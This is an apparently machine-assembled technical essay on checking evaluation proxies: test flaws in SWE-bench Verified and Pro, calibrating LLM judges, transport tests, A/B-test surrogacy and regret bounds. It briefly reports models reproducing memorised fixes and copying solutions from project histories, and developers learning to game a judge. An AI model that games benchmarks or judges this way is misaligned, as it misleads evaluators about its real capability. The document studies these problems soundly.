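Tests can also check for details that the issue never mentions. In one Django issue, a date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The tests require the exact result "0-0-0", so a patch that stops the crash but returns something else fails, even if its result is just as reasonable.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked two judge models to find tests that were too strict. The judges saw only the issue and the tests, and a task counted as flagged only if both judged its tests too strict. On held-out validation tasks, they flagged 89% of those that human audits had identified as too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those that appeared fine. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%). The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

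A low success rate could mean that the flagged tasks are harder. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests on these tasks and reran 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% now passed. Looser tests let more patches through even when the originals were fair, so Aggarwal and Hu also made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches there passed. When the model was allowed to leave tests unchanged and didn't see the judges' reasons, it changed no tests on the unflagged tasks, and 49% of the failed patches on flagged tasks passed. This comparison isn't fully independent, because the same model was also one of the judges.

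Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound, since some of those patches may be wrong in a way that the loosened test no longer checks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in another 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks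 have serious flaws by this audit's count.

METR found much less of this problem. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The 95% Wilson interval for one in 27 runs from 1% to 18%, so the sample is too small to establish how common the problem is. Maintainers also apply a stricter standard, and may reject a patch for poor code even if it resolves the issue.

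### Memorised fixes and rejected patches

A model can pass an overly strict test if it has memorized the original fix. The projects in SWE-bench Verified are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

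The verdict on the stored patch may still be correct, since a remembered fix works as well as an original one. But the results can mislead an evaluator who uses them to choose an agent for private code, where the agent has no fix to remember. Contamination therefore undermines conclusions about agents more than it undermines a check of whether a proxy identifies working patches.

Maintainers may also reject patches that work. METR recorded why maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests. Some patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly by producing patches whose only fault was code quality, and GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Anthropic models. These differences would not show up in test results alone. The agents had a single attempt and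 no feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that they can't write acceptable patches.

The benchmark's scores for size, locality and focus might capture part of what maintainers care about, but this needs to be checked. Having maintainers accept or reject a random sample of the stored patches would show whether these scores predict acceptance among patches that pass the tests.

### What the errors do to the check

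Weak tests raise scores and strict tests lower them, so the errors partly cancel in the average. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests reduced scores by 14.6 points on average, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser ones would raise them by up to 9 points for a typical submission. Both studies cover the top 30 public submissions, although not necessarily the same ones. Together, the studies suggest that scores are very roughly 5 to 15 points too high.

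A proxy has to score individual patches, where the errors don't cancel. Suppose 750 of an evaluator's 1,000 patches pass the tests, but a fifth of the passing patches are wrong and a fifth of the failing ones are correct.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 600 | 150 |
| Fails the tests | 50 | 200 |

The test result correctly shows whether a patch works 80% of the time, but the squared correlation between the two is only 0.30. If every patch that failed the tests were wrong, the squared correlation would rise only to 0.50. So even when test results account for 97% of a target's variance, the target may poorly predict which patches work. The invented numbers resemble those of the top submissions. A pool with more weak agents would probably show a higher correlation, because more of its patches would be obviously broken.

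The errors may also favour some proxies over others. If the tests reject correct patches that differ from the original fix, a proxy that rewards resemblance to typical human fixes will appear to predict success better than it does. Collecting more labels won't reveal this, because they come from the same tests.

### The benchmark's current standing

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a similar but harder benchmark. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company withdrew its recommendation. The ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied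 solutions from the projects' histories.

Other results suggest that moving to SWE-bench Pro would not solve the problem. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of its 731 public tasks as too strict, although their false-flag rate on these tasks is unknown. On a sample of 150 tasks, Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

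Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but the research organisation still runs it, using the 484 tasks that work reliably on its systems. To prevent agents from looking up the answer, it blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the solution. These steps can't remove what a model learned in training. Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks contain errors now looks too low.

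The benchmark is still useful for checking a proxy if the evaluator also varies the definition of success as part of the sweep. The patches are already stored, so recalculating c₁ only requires running different tests on them. Yu and colleagues have released their stronger tests, and Aggarwal and Hu have released their code and data. An evaluator could compare the proxies under the original, stronger and looser tests, and once more without the 117 flagged tasks. If the preferred proxy changes between these versions, the next labels to collect are expert reviews of the patches on which the tests disagree, and of a random sample of the rest to catch errors that all the tests share.

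## Testing whether the fit carries over to a new model or a new change

In the summarisation and coding checks, every system being compared has trusted labels. More often, an evaluator fits a proxy to the outputs of existing models and then wants to use it to score a new one. The proxy can be wrong about the new model even on identical prompts, because the new model may write in a style that the judge overrates. Landesberg and Narayan check for this by labelling a small sample of the new model's outputs.

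Some targets, such as the effect of a new product version on how many customers come back, can't be labelled on a single output. Companies measure these effects with A/B tests, which randomly give some users the old version and others the new one. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) works out when a proxy can replace the A/B test.

### Converting judge scores into predicted rewards

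Landesberg and Narayan start with labelled outputs from one existing configuration, meaning a model together with its instructions. They convert judge scores into predicted rewards by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. Here is an invented example with five outputs:

| Judge's score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
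| Trusted label | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Predicted reward | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. The predictions therefore have the same average as the labels, 0.42. The curve is flat beyond the labelled scores, so an output with a judge score of 0.97 also gets 0.80. Landesberg and Narayan treat it as a warning sign if more than 5% of a new model's scores fall outside the labelled range.

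A two-stage version first combines the judge's score with the answer's length, then fits the curve to the combination. In the experiment, this raised the share of configuration pairs ranked in the right order from 91.8% to 94.4%, but the typical error in levels also rose, from 0.022 to 0.026.

### The transport test

Let f(S) be the predicted reward for an output with judge score S, and let Y be its trusted label. Averaging over the outputs of a new model a gives

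E_a[Y] − E_a[f(S)] = E_a[Y − f(S)].

The left side is the error in the model's reported level, and the right side is the model's mean residual. They are equal by algebra, whatever causes the judge's mistakes. The evaluator can therefore label a random sample of the new model's outputs, calculate the mean residual and test whether it differs from zero.

Suppose 200 labelled outputs have a mean residual of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error is 0.25/√200 = 0.018, so the mean is 2.3 standard errors below zero, with a p-value of about 0.024. The model fails at the usual 5% threshold but passes if the evaluator is testing four models and divides the threshold by four to limit false alarms.

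When a model fails the test, Landesberg and Narayan recommend either refitting the curve with labels from that model or not reporting its level. Adding the mean residual to the estimate would also fix the level, but they advise against this by default because it corrects only the average.

The researchers tried the test on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 supplying the trusted labels. They fitted the curve to answers from Llama 3.3 70B. It carried over to a second run of the same model, to the same model with different instructions, and to the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed on a fifth configuration, which was instructed to give confusing, low-quality answers. The mean residual was −0.31, meaning the calibrated judge overrated those answers by an average of 31 points out of 100.

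The paper says this error did not change the ranking, because the unhelpful configuration's "corrected value" of about 0.48 is still well below the others' 0.75. But 0.48 is probably the uncorrected estimate, which would put the true value closer to 0.17. If 0.48 already included the correction, the uncorrected estimate would have been 0.79, ranking the unhelpful configuration first. That would have reversed four of the ten pairs, yet the calibrated method ordered over 90% of pairs correctly.

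Calibration also improves the 95% confidence intervals, which never contained the true value when computed from raw judge scores. With calibrated scores, they contained it 15 to 52% of the time when the calculation ignored the uncertainty from fitting the curve to few labels. Refitting the curve in every bootstrap sample and correcting for the mean residual raised the figure to about 95%. These results exclude the unhelpful configuration, so they apply only where the curve carries over.

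The experiment is a fairly easy test because the configurations that passed all use Llama models and the one that failed was deliberately designed to be bad. The judge and the labeller also both come from OpenAI, so a bias they share would not show up in the residuals. In a separate result on short programming problems labelled by unit tests, GPT-4o-mini's scores for its own code were too high by 0.065 on average, even after calibration. This is closer to a realistic failure.

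### How many labels the test needs

If σ is the standard deviation of the residuals and δ is the smallest bias that matters, the required number of labels is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)².

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a bias of size δ. With σ = 0.25 and δ = 0.03, the test needs about 545 labels.

| Labels | Smallest bias detected 80% of the time |
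|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.05 |
| 545 | 0.03 |
| 2,180 | 0.015 |

Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per configuration. That is plenty to detect an error of 0.31, but with 100 labels a bias of 0.03 would go unnoticed 78% of the time. Testing four models with the stricter threshold raises the number of labels needed per model from 545 to about 775.

The labelled outputs also have to be representative. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that Meta uses to check proxies, which tests the labelled sample before anything else. In one case, the company wanted to know how common scams were on a messaging platform, but its expert labels came from a review queue full of suspicious accounts. The experts marked 31.9% of the labelled accounts as scams. Reweighting the sample to resemble the whole platform lowered the estimate to 3.0%,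 and even that was unreliable because a few accounts carried most of the weight. An evaluator who labels only the outputs that users complained about would have the same problem.

An evaluator with a random sample of labels from the new model could skip the test and always correct the estimate, as prediction-powered inference does. Darmon and colleagues prove that this increases the expected squared error when the proxy was already good enough. For example, a correction based on 100 labels adds a standard error of about 0.025, so it makes the estimate worse on average if the bias is smaller than that. Correcting still seems safer for a single report on one model, since nobody knows the bias in advance. The test is more useful when the evaluator wants to keep using the same curve, for instance on next month's outputs from the same model.

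### Errors that cancel in the average

Large errors in opposite directions can cancel, leaving a mean residual of zero. In this invented example, the proxy matches the target reward exactly for the old model, and the two types of input are equally common.

| | New model, predicted | New model, true | Old model, predicted and true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy inputs | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Hard inputs | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

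The new model's residuals are −0.08 and +0.08, so it passes the transport test and its reported average of 0.60 is correct. But a router that follows the proxy will choose the wrong model for every input and lose 0.03 each time.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest sorting the labelled outputs by score into ten equal groups and checking the mean residual in each, but this takes many labels. With 545 labels, each group has about 55, and the test can reliably detect a bias in one group only if it is at least about 0.095, or 0.12 after allowing for ten tests. If the outputs were split into a low-scoring and a high-scoring half instead, the test could detect a bias of about 0.04 in either half, which is enough to catch the errors in the example. If the evaluator plans to route by topic or language, it makes sense to also group the outputs that way.

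### Why a better model can fail the test

The calibration curve can fail even if the judge is equally accurate on both models. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, and the old model is right half the time. Then 80% of the old model's accepted answers are correct, as are 20% of its rejected ones, so the curve assigns 0.8 to accepted answers and 0.2 to rejected ones.

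Now suppose a new model is right 80% of the time. The judge accepts 68% of its answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the predicted level is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.61, which is 19 points too low. The curve gives a rejected answer the same value for both models, even though one from the new model is much more likely to be correct.

Landesberg and Narayan found the same effect in pairs of Chatbot Arena answers. When the first answer won 30% of the calibration pairs but about 51% of the test pairs, their estimate was 0.14 too low. The older correction, which uses the judge's error rates, had almost no bias, and it gives exactly 0.8 in the example. But when the calibration and test pairs matched, its confidence intervals were nine times as wide as theirs. So the older correction is worth considering when a new model is likely to be much better or worse than the old one and fresh labels are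 scarce.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether an easy-to-measure signal, the gap between accuracy on old and new data, can reveal such failures. In 1,176 cases, they fitted an adjustment to a judge's probabilities on one task and applied it to another. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the error after the transfer was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 for answers from a second model. They also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task from unlabelled outputs alone.

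Refitting a one-parameter adjustment on 16 labels from the new task worked better than carrying over a two-parameter adjustment from the old task. The "harm rate" (presumably the share of cases where the adjustment made things worse) was 0.09 for the refitted adjustment and 0.34 for the carried-over one. These rates are rough because each task had only 40 questions and most of the judges were small models.

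The evaluator should repeat the transport test after changing the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the bias towards long answers varies between model families, so a correction tuned for one provider may not work for another. The transport test uses stored prompts, so it can't catch a change in what users ask, such as the one in Li's email example.

### When the target is the result of an A/B test

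Schultzberg's running example is an AI customer-support agent. In the offline evaluation, or eval, a judge decides whether each reply is correct. The target is the share of customers whose problem stays solved for seven days without help from a human. The team wants to know whether a change that raises the eval score will also improve the target.

Even if a judge agrees well with people on single replies, its scores may not track the target reward for a new model or a new change. In the invented example below, the judge scores detailed replies higher, and detailed replies solve more problems in both versions of the agent.

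| | Share of detailed replies | Solved by detailed replies | Solved by short replies | Solved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| New version | 90% | 65% | 55% | 64% |

The new version mostly pads its replies. The judge likes 40 points more of them, but the share of problems solved falls by 6 points. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It is well known in medicine, where a blood test can predict which patients survive and still predict poorly which drugs save lives. The transport test would detect the paradox here if the team could record which replies solved the problem. The old version's rates predict that 78% of problems will be solved (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60%), but only 64% are, so the mean residual is −0.14.

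Schultzberg argues that the relevant property is trial-level surrogacy, or how well changes in the proxy predict changes in the target across many product changes. Agreement on single outputs doesn't guarantee this property, and an example from Darmon and colleagues shows that it isn't required either. Meta wanted to know how product changes affected customers' failure to pay, which takes at least 60 days to measure, so it used a model to predict the outcome immediately. The predictions for individual cases were too noisy to pass the toolkit's precision checks. But across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the predicted effects explained 82% of the variance in the actual effects and had the right sign in 23 comparisons. Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality. The company now uses the predictions to decide whether a change helps or hurts, but waits for the real outcome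 when it needs to know the size of the effect.

### Correcting for noise in past experiments

To estimate trial-level surrogacy, a team collects past changes and records each one's effect on the eval and in the A/B test. Both effects contain random error, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. This is called attenuation. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 and the measurement error adds 1. The true effects on the target have a variance of 0.09 and the error adds another 0.09. If the true effects have an R² of 0.6, the team will observe

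4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) × 0.6 = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that saw 0.24 might wrongly abandon a useful eval. Each experiment reports its own standard error, so the team can subtract the error variances from the observed variances and recover 0.6. The corrected figure is still imprecise. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as signal in both measures, the corrected estimates averaged 0.53 with a typical error of 0.17, while the uncorrected estimates averaged 0.13.

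Schultzberg then turns the relationship into a rule. The team launches a change without an A/B test if the chance that it fails to help users is at most 10%, drops it if the chance that it helps is at most 10%, and tests everything else. In the running example, the team launches changes that gain at least 2.94 points on the eval and drops those that lose at least 3.02. It therefore launches 14% of changes and drops 6% without a test, and still has to test the other 80%. With an R² of 0.3, it would launch under 3% of changes without a test.

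The rule assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve. Schultzberg simulated a mixture in which one change in five followed a weaker relationship. The overall R² estimate was accurate, but 26% of the launches failed to help users.

### A judge that treats two versions differently

Subtracting the noise doesn't remove a judge's bias. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the bias only shrinks the measured effect. For example, if the share of good replies rises from 63% to 65%, and the judge accepts 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, the measured rise is 1.7 percentage points instead of 2.

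| | Old version | New version | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good replies | 63% | 65% | +2.0 points |
| Accepted, same accuracy on both | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.7 points |
| Accepted, if the judge accepts only 87% of the new version's good replies | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 points |

In the last row, the judge's acceptance rate for good replies falls by three points, which makes a real improvement look like a loss. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, a measured change of −0.25 could reflect a true change anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2.

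People can label replies from both versions to measure the judge's accuracy on each, but detecting a small difference takes many labels. Telling 87% accuracy from 90% with 80% power takes about 1,770 good replies per version, so people would need to label roughly 2,750 replies from each. A team might reserve this for changes likely to affect the judge's accuracy, such as switching the agent to a model from the judge's own family.

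### Results from real changes

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public record of experiments in which a news site showed visitors different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the target was the share of visitors who clicked. The corrected R² was only 0.023. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to launch a change, so none qualified and all went to an A/B test.

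Noise can't explain this result, because it would have reduced the R² by only about a third. A more likely cause is that the judge scored informativeness while the outcome was clicks, and a headline that holds back the point of the story may get more clicks. The test shows that the rule rejects an unsuitable eval, but it provides little evidence about evals designed to predict the outcome.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used the same archive but asked GPT-4o-mini to predict the click rate itself. In 417 experiments, phrasing a headline as a question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The model's raw predictions, averaged over ten attempts per headline, showed a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The best calibration raised this to 0.079 points. About a third of the effect is still missing, though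 Persson and colleagues say that calibration closes the gap because the remainder is within sampling error. Asking the judge about the click rate directly seems to help. However, this result is the average effect of one kind of change, so it doesn't show how well the predictions would sort good changes from bad ones.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a Meta chatbot. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours. They then used earlier experiments to convert differences in its score into predicted differences in seven-day engagement. They fixed this conversion before testing it on 113 later A/B comparisons, and counted a prediction as correct if it and the A/B test both found a clear effect in the same direction. The converted predictions reached an F1 score of 81.1%, compared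 with 34.3% for the raw classifier. F1 combines the share of predicted effects that were real with the share of real effects that the method found. The converted predictions were never in the wrong direction, while the raw classifier's were 31 times.

The 113 comparisons come from eight experiments, and some share the same versions, so they provide less evidence than 113 independent comparisons would. Agreement was also weaker when the two versions used models of similar capability, which is when a team most needs help choosing between them. Li and colleagues use the predictions to choose which candidates to test, but still rely on A/B tests for launch decisions.

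Many teams have far less evidence. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot project that developed seven model versions mainly using offline metrics and ran small A/B tests on three of them. All three tests estimated an improvement, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. If improvements and declines were equally likely, three tests would all show improvements one time in eight. Darmon and colleagues' toolkit flags any comparison across fewer than five experiments as unreliable.

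### Which past changes to include

Adding unrelated changes to get a larger sample can make the eval seem to track the target when it doesn't. Suppose a team's prompt edits mostly lower both the eval and the target, while its model upgrades mostly raise both. Within each group, how much the eval moves doesn't predict how much the target moves. Schultzberg shows that such groups can each have an R² of zero but an R² of 0.81 when combined. The combined figure mostly reflects the difference between edits and upgrades, which the team already knew about.

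In a more realistic simulation, one group had an R² of 0.72, the other 0.02, and the two combined 0.27. Under the combined rule with a 5% risk limit, 10.6% of launches in the group with the weaker fit failed to help. The team should therefore define the groups before looking at the results and check whether the slope between eval and target is the same in each.

The records may also be selective. If a team ran A/B tests only on changes that had already done well on the eval, the noise correction can be badly wrong. In one of Schultzberg's examples, it gives an R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6. Scoring the same user sessions for both the eval and the A/B test can inflate the estimate too, because the two measurements then share random errors. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, the estimated R² rose from about 0.6 to 0.86.

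### Random audits after deployment

Once a team launches changes based on the eval alone, it no longer learns how those changes affect users. Schultzberg simulates a product in which, from some point on, changes with large eval gains stop helping users, for example because developers have learned how to get high scores from the judge. The share of launches that fail to help rises to 31%, although the launch rule was supposed to keep it to at most 10%. The team still runs A/B tests on changes with middling eval results, but the results of those tests look almost normal, and monitoring them detects the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

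The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random share of the changes that the rule would launch anyway. With 40% of launches audited, the team detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically 3.5 periods after it began. The simulated team launches about 19 changes per period, so detection takes roughly 27 audits. A team that launches two changes a month would need almost three years to run that many at a 40% audit rate. It would do better to audit every launch, though it would then avoid few tests.

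### What the two checks cost

| | Transport test | Trial-level check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | whether to report a new model's calibrated score | whether to launch a change without an A/B test |
| Data | trusted labels on the new model's outputs | past changes with both an eval result and an A/B result |
| Typical amount | 545 labels to detect a bias of 0.03 | 100 to 200 changes of the same kind |
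| Repeat | for each new model or judge | continuously, through random audits |

In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, labelling all 25,000 outputs with GPT-5 would cost $55, while their method costs $4.05 without the transport tests. At the same prices, 545 labels for each of the four new configurations would add $4.80. This more than doubles the cost, to $8.85, which is still about a sixth of the cost of full labelling. If human experts provided the labels instead and needed an hour for each, as they did per comparison for *GDPval*, one transport test would take 545 hours of their time.

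Judge scores for the trial-level check are cheap. Scoring 1,000 tasks for both versions of 200 past changes would cost about $56 at those prices, plus the cost of rerunning the old versions. The main constraint is the time the A/B tests take. Running 200 seven-day tests one after another would take almost four years, so the check suits companies that already have a large archive of past tests.

Even then, the rule saves only a modest number of A/B tests. In Schultzberg's running example, it decides about 20 of every 100 changes without a test, and auditing 40% of the launches reduces the saving to about 14. A team with fewer past experiments can still use its eval to decide which changes to test first, since a wrong choice wastes a test but doesn't expose every user to a harmful change.

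## What a passed check does and does not prove

A proxy can pass every check described so far and still fail in use. How much a pass proves depends on the kind of evidence behind it, and Jin and Syrgkanis sort their results into three tiers.

| Tier | Content | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Identification theorem | randomised labels and replay together determine the target | any data that meet the five assumptions, in unlimited amounts |
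| Results about ideal estimators | which proxy would win if the evaluator knew the best coefficients | unlimited randomised labels |
| Empirical diagnostics | R², regret and the effect of changing the target | these particular summaries, patches and simulated users |

The R² and sweep results belong with the diagnostics because they don't measure the conditions that the theorems require. Under one theorem, the ideal pooled-residual proxy beats the ideal pooled proxy if the log-only predictor plus a linear function of the auxiliary features comes closer to the target than any linear function of the full text features. To check this, an evaluator would need to know the target for the whole population. The R² of the auxiliary features alone doesn't measure this condition, and it comes from a small sample. Jin and Syrgkanis accordingly describe the diagnostics as "not additional theorems".

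The two real-task benchmarks don't test the identification theorem either, since they store only one output per pair. Jin and Syrgkanis also ran a simulation with their own reward formula, five replayed outputs per pair and six strengths of user influence on the log. With 100 randomised labels and 20,000 log records, the randomised-only proxy had the lowest regret in five of the six settings. With 2,000 log records, it had the lowest regret in none. Its regret doesn't depend on the log, so the best log-based proxy's regret must have risen by at least 0.0019 in each of those five settings as the log grew. The theorems don't predict this pattern. Perhaps the log-based proxies fit the users' bias more closely with the larger log, or perhaps the differences are due to chance.

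### Ideal and noisy corrections

The corrected-log proxy shows how far a result about ideal estimators can be from practice. Let b(z) = f(z) − r*(z) be the log-only predictor's error on output z, and let ‖b‖² be the average of b(z)² over the randomised population. The ideal correction h is the function of the auxiliary features that comes closest to b. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that subtracting a share α of it changes the expected squared error by

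−(2α − α²) × ‖h‖².

This is never positive for α between 0 and 1, so an ideal correction never hurts. The proof splits b into h and a remainder uncorrelated with h. The correction shrinks h to (1 − α)h and leaves the remainder unchanged.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the correction from a limited number of labels. If the estimate is h̃, the change in expected squared error becomes

α²‖h̃‖² − 2α⟨b, h̃⟩,

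where ⟨b, h̃⟩ is the average of b(z) × h̃(z). Suppose the ideal correction has a root-mean-square size of 0.1, and the estimate adds noise of size 0.15 that is uncorrelated with b. Then ‖h̃‖² is 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0325, and ⟨b, h̃⟩ is 0.01.

| Weight α | Change with the ideal correction | Change with the noisy correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | −0.0052 | −0.0031 |
| 0.62 | −0.0086 | about 0 |
| 1 | −0.0100 | +0.0125 |

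Applying the full noisy correction makes the predictions worse than using the log-only predictor alone. The best weight for the correction is 0.01/0.0325, or about 0.31, which gives less than a third of the ideal correction's improvement.

Noise of this size is realistic. For the summaries, Jin and Syrgkanis compress the auxiliary features to 16 numbers. In an ordinary regression on 16 features, with label noise of standard deviation 0.3, the squared size of the noise in the estimate is roughly 16 × 0.09/n for n labels, so the noise has size 0.15 with 64 labels. Full correction helps only once the noise is smaller than the ideal correction, which takes about 144 labels. A penalty on large coefficients reduces the noise, but it also shrinks the useful part of the correction.

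The best weight also depends on b, which is unknown, so the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same few labels. This helps explain why the corrected-log proxy had higher regret than the log-only proxy in all four combinations of log size and label budget on the smooth summarisation target. The theorem still holds, because it concerns the squared error of an ideal correction, not the regret of an estimated one.

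Another of their results does allow for a finite sample, in the special case where the log-only predictor and the target are both linear in the auxiliary features. A penalised fit to the randomised labels normally pulls each coefficient towards zero, while the corrected-log proxy pulls it towards the log's value. With a single feature, the corrected-log proxy therefore has the lower expected error exactly when the log's coefficient is closer than zero to the true coefficient. If the true coefficient is 0.5, using the log lowers the expected error when its coefficient is 0.8 but raises it when its coefficient is 1.2. Here too, the condition depends on the unknown true value, so an evaluator can use the result to explain why a proxy did well or badly, but not to choose between proxies in advance.

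### How average error limits regret

Jin and Syrgkanis measure regret directly and don't derive it from the error, but a few lines of algebra connect the two. For one input, let a* be the best model, let â be the model with the highest proxy score, and let e(a) be the proxy's score for model a minus the target. The regret is then

q(a*) − q(â) = [proxy score of a* − proxy score of â] + e(â) − e(a*).

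The bracket can't be positive, because â has the highest proxy score. The regret is therefore at most e(â) − e(a*). The square of a difference is at most twice the sum of the two squares, and those two squared errors can't exceed the sum over all the models. Averaging over inputs gives

mean regret ≤ √(2 × |A| × MSE),

where |A| is the number of models and MSE is the mean squared error over every pair of input and model.

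| RMSE | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The bound is informative for two models but often useless for 20. Proxy S, the earlier example that chose the wrong model on every input, had an RMSE of 0.06 and a regret of 0.10, close to the two-model bound of 0.12. With 20 models, the same RMSE gives a bound of 0.38. If the target has a standard deviation of 0.2, that is almost two standard deviations, even though the RMSE corresponds to an R² of 0.91, which most people would call an excellent fit.

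Such a loss requires the proxy to score 18 models perfectly, underrate the best one by 0.19 and overrate a much worse one by 0.19. Real errors are usually spread more evenly, which makes regret far lower, but an average error can't rule this pattern out.

The evaluator can tighten the bound by subtracting the proxy's average error on each input, since shared errors cancel. For proxy T from the same example, this lowers the RMSE from 0.33 to 0.04 and the bound from 0.66 to 0.08. Its actual regret was zero. The evaluator should also subtract the variance of the label noise from the measured MSE, or the noise will inflate the bound.

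A limit on the largest error would be better still, because regret can't exceed twice that limit, however many models are compared. A test on a sample can't establish such a limit, since the largest error may be on an output outside the sample.

### Selecting outputs by their scores

The bound applies to a choice among a few models whose errors the evaluator has measured. A developer who trains a model against the proxy, or generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, is choosing from a much larger set. A limit on a reward model's expected error can't in general guarantee low regret, a result that *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) attributes to *The Perils of Optimising Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025).

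Selecting outputs by proxy score changes which outputs matter. In this invented example, 99% of a model's answers have target values spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the proxy scores them perfectly. The other 1% are worthless, with a target value of 0, but the proxy scores them at 1. On a random sample of answers, the proxy's correlation with the target is 0.93 and its RMSE is 0.10. The table shows what happens when the developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

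| Answers generated | Chance of keeping a worthless answer | Average target of the kept answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.33 |

With the same proxy, mild selection helps a great deal, but strong selection does harm. The fit measured on random answers applies only to the first row.

An evaluator who only ranks finished models faces a weaker version of the problem. If 20 models are equally good and the proxy's errors for them are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the proxy will overrate the top-scoring model by about 0.09 on average. That model's score therefore needs checking with fresh labels before the evaluator reports it.

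Some guarantees still hold after a model is optimised against the proxy, but they are weaker. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) studies training that maximises a reward minus a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the original model. Ideally, this training multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/λ) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Errors in the proxy are exponentiated too, so overrating an output by 0.2 multiplies its probability, before rescaling, by an extra factor of 1.2 at λ = 1 and 7.4 at λ = 0.1.

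They also prove that training on the proxy instead of the target loses at most

C × (standard deviation of the target) × (RMSE of the proxy on the original model's outputs),

where C can be as large as e^(2 × largest reward/λ)/λ. The table applies this worst case to rewards between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 and an RMSE of 0.06.

| Penalty λ | Largest boost to one output relative to another | Guaranteed limit on the loss |
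|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 58 million |

No loss can exceed 1 on this scale, so the bounds in the last two rows provide no guarantee. A small average error limits the developer's loss only if training hardly changes the model.

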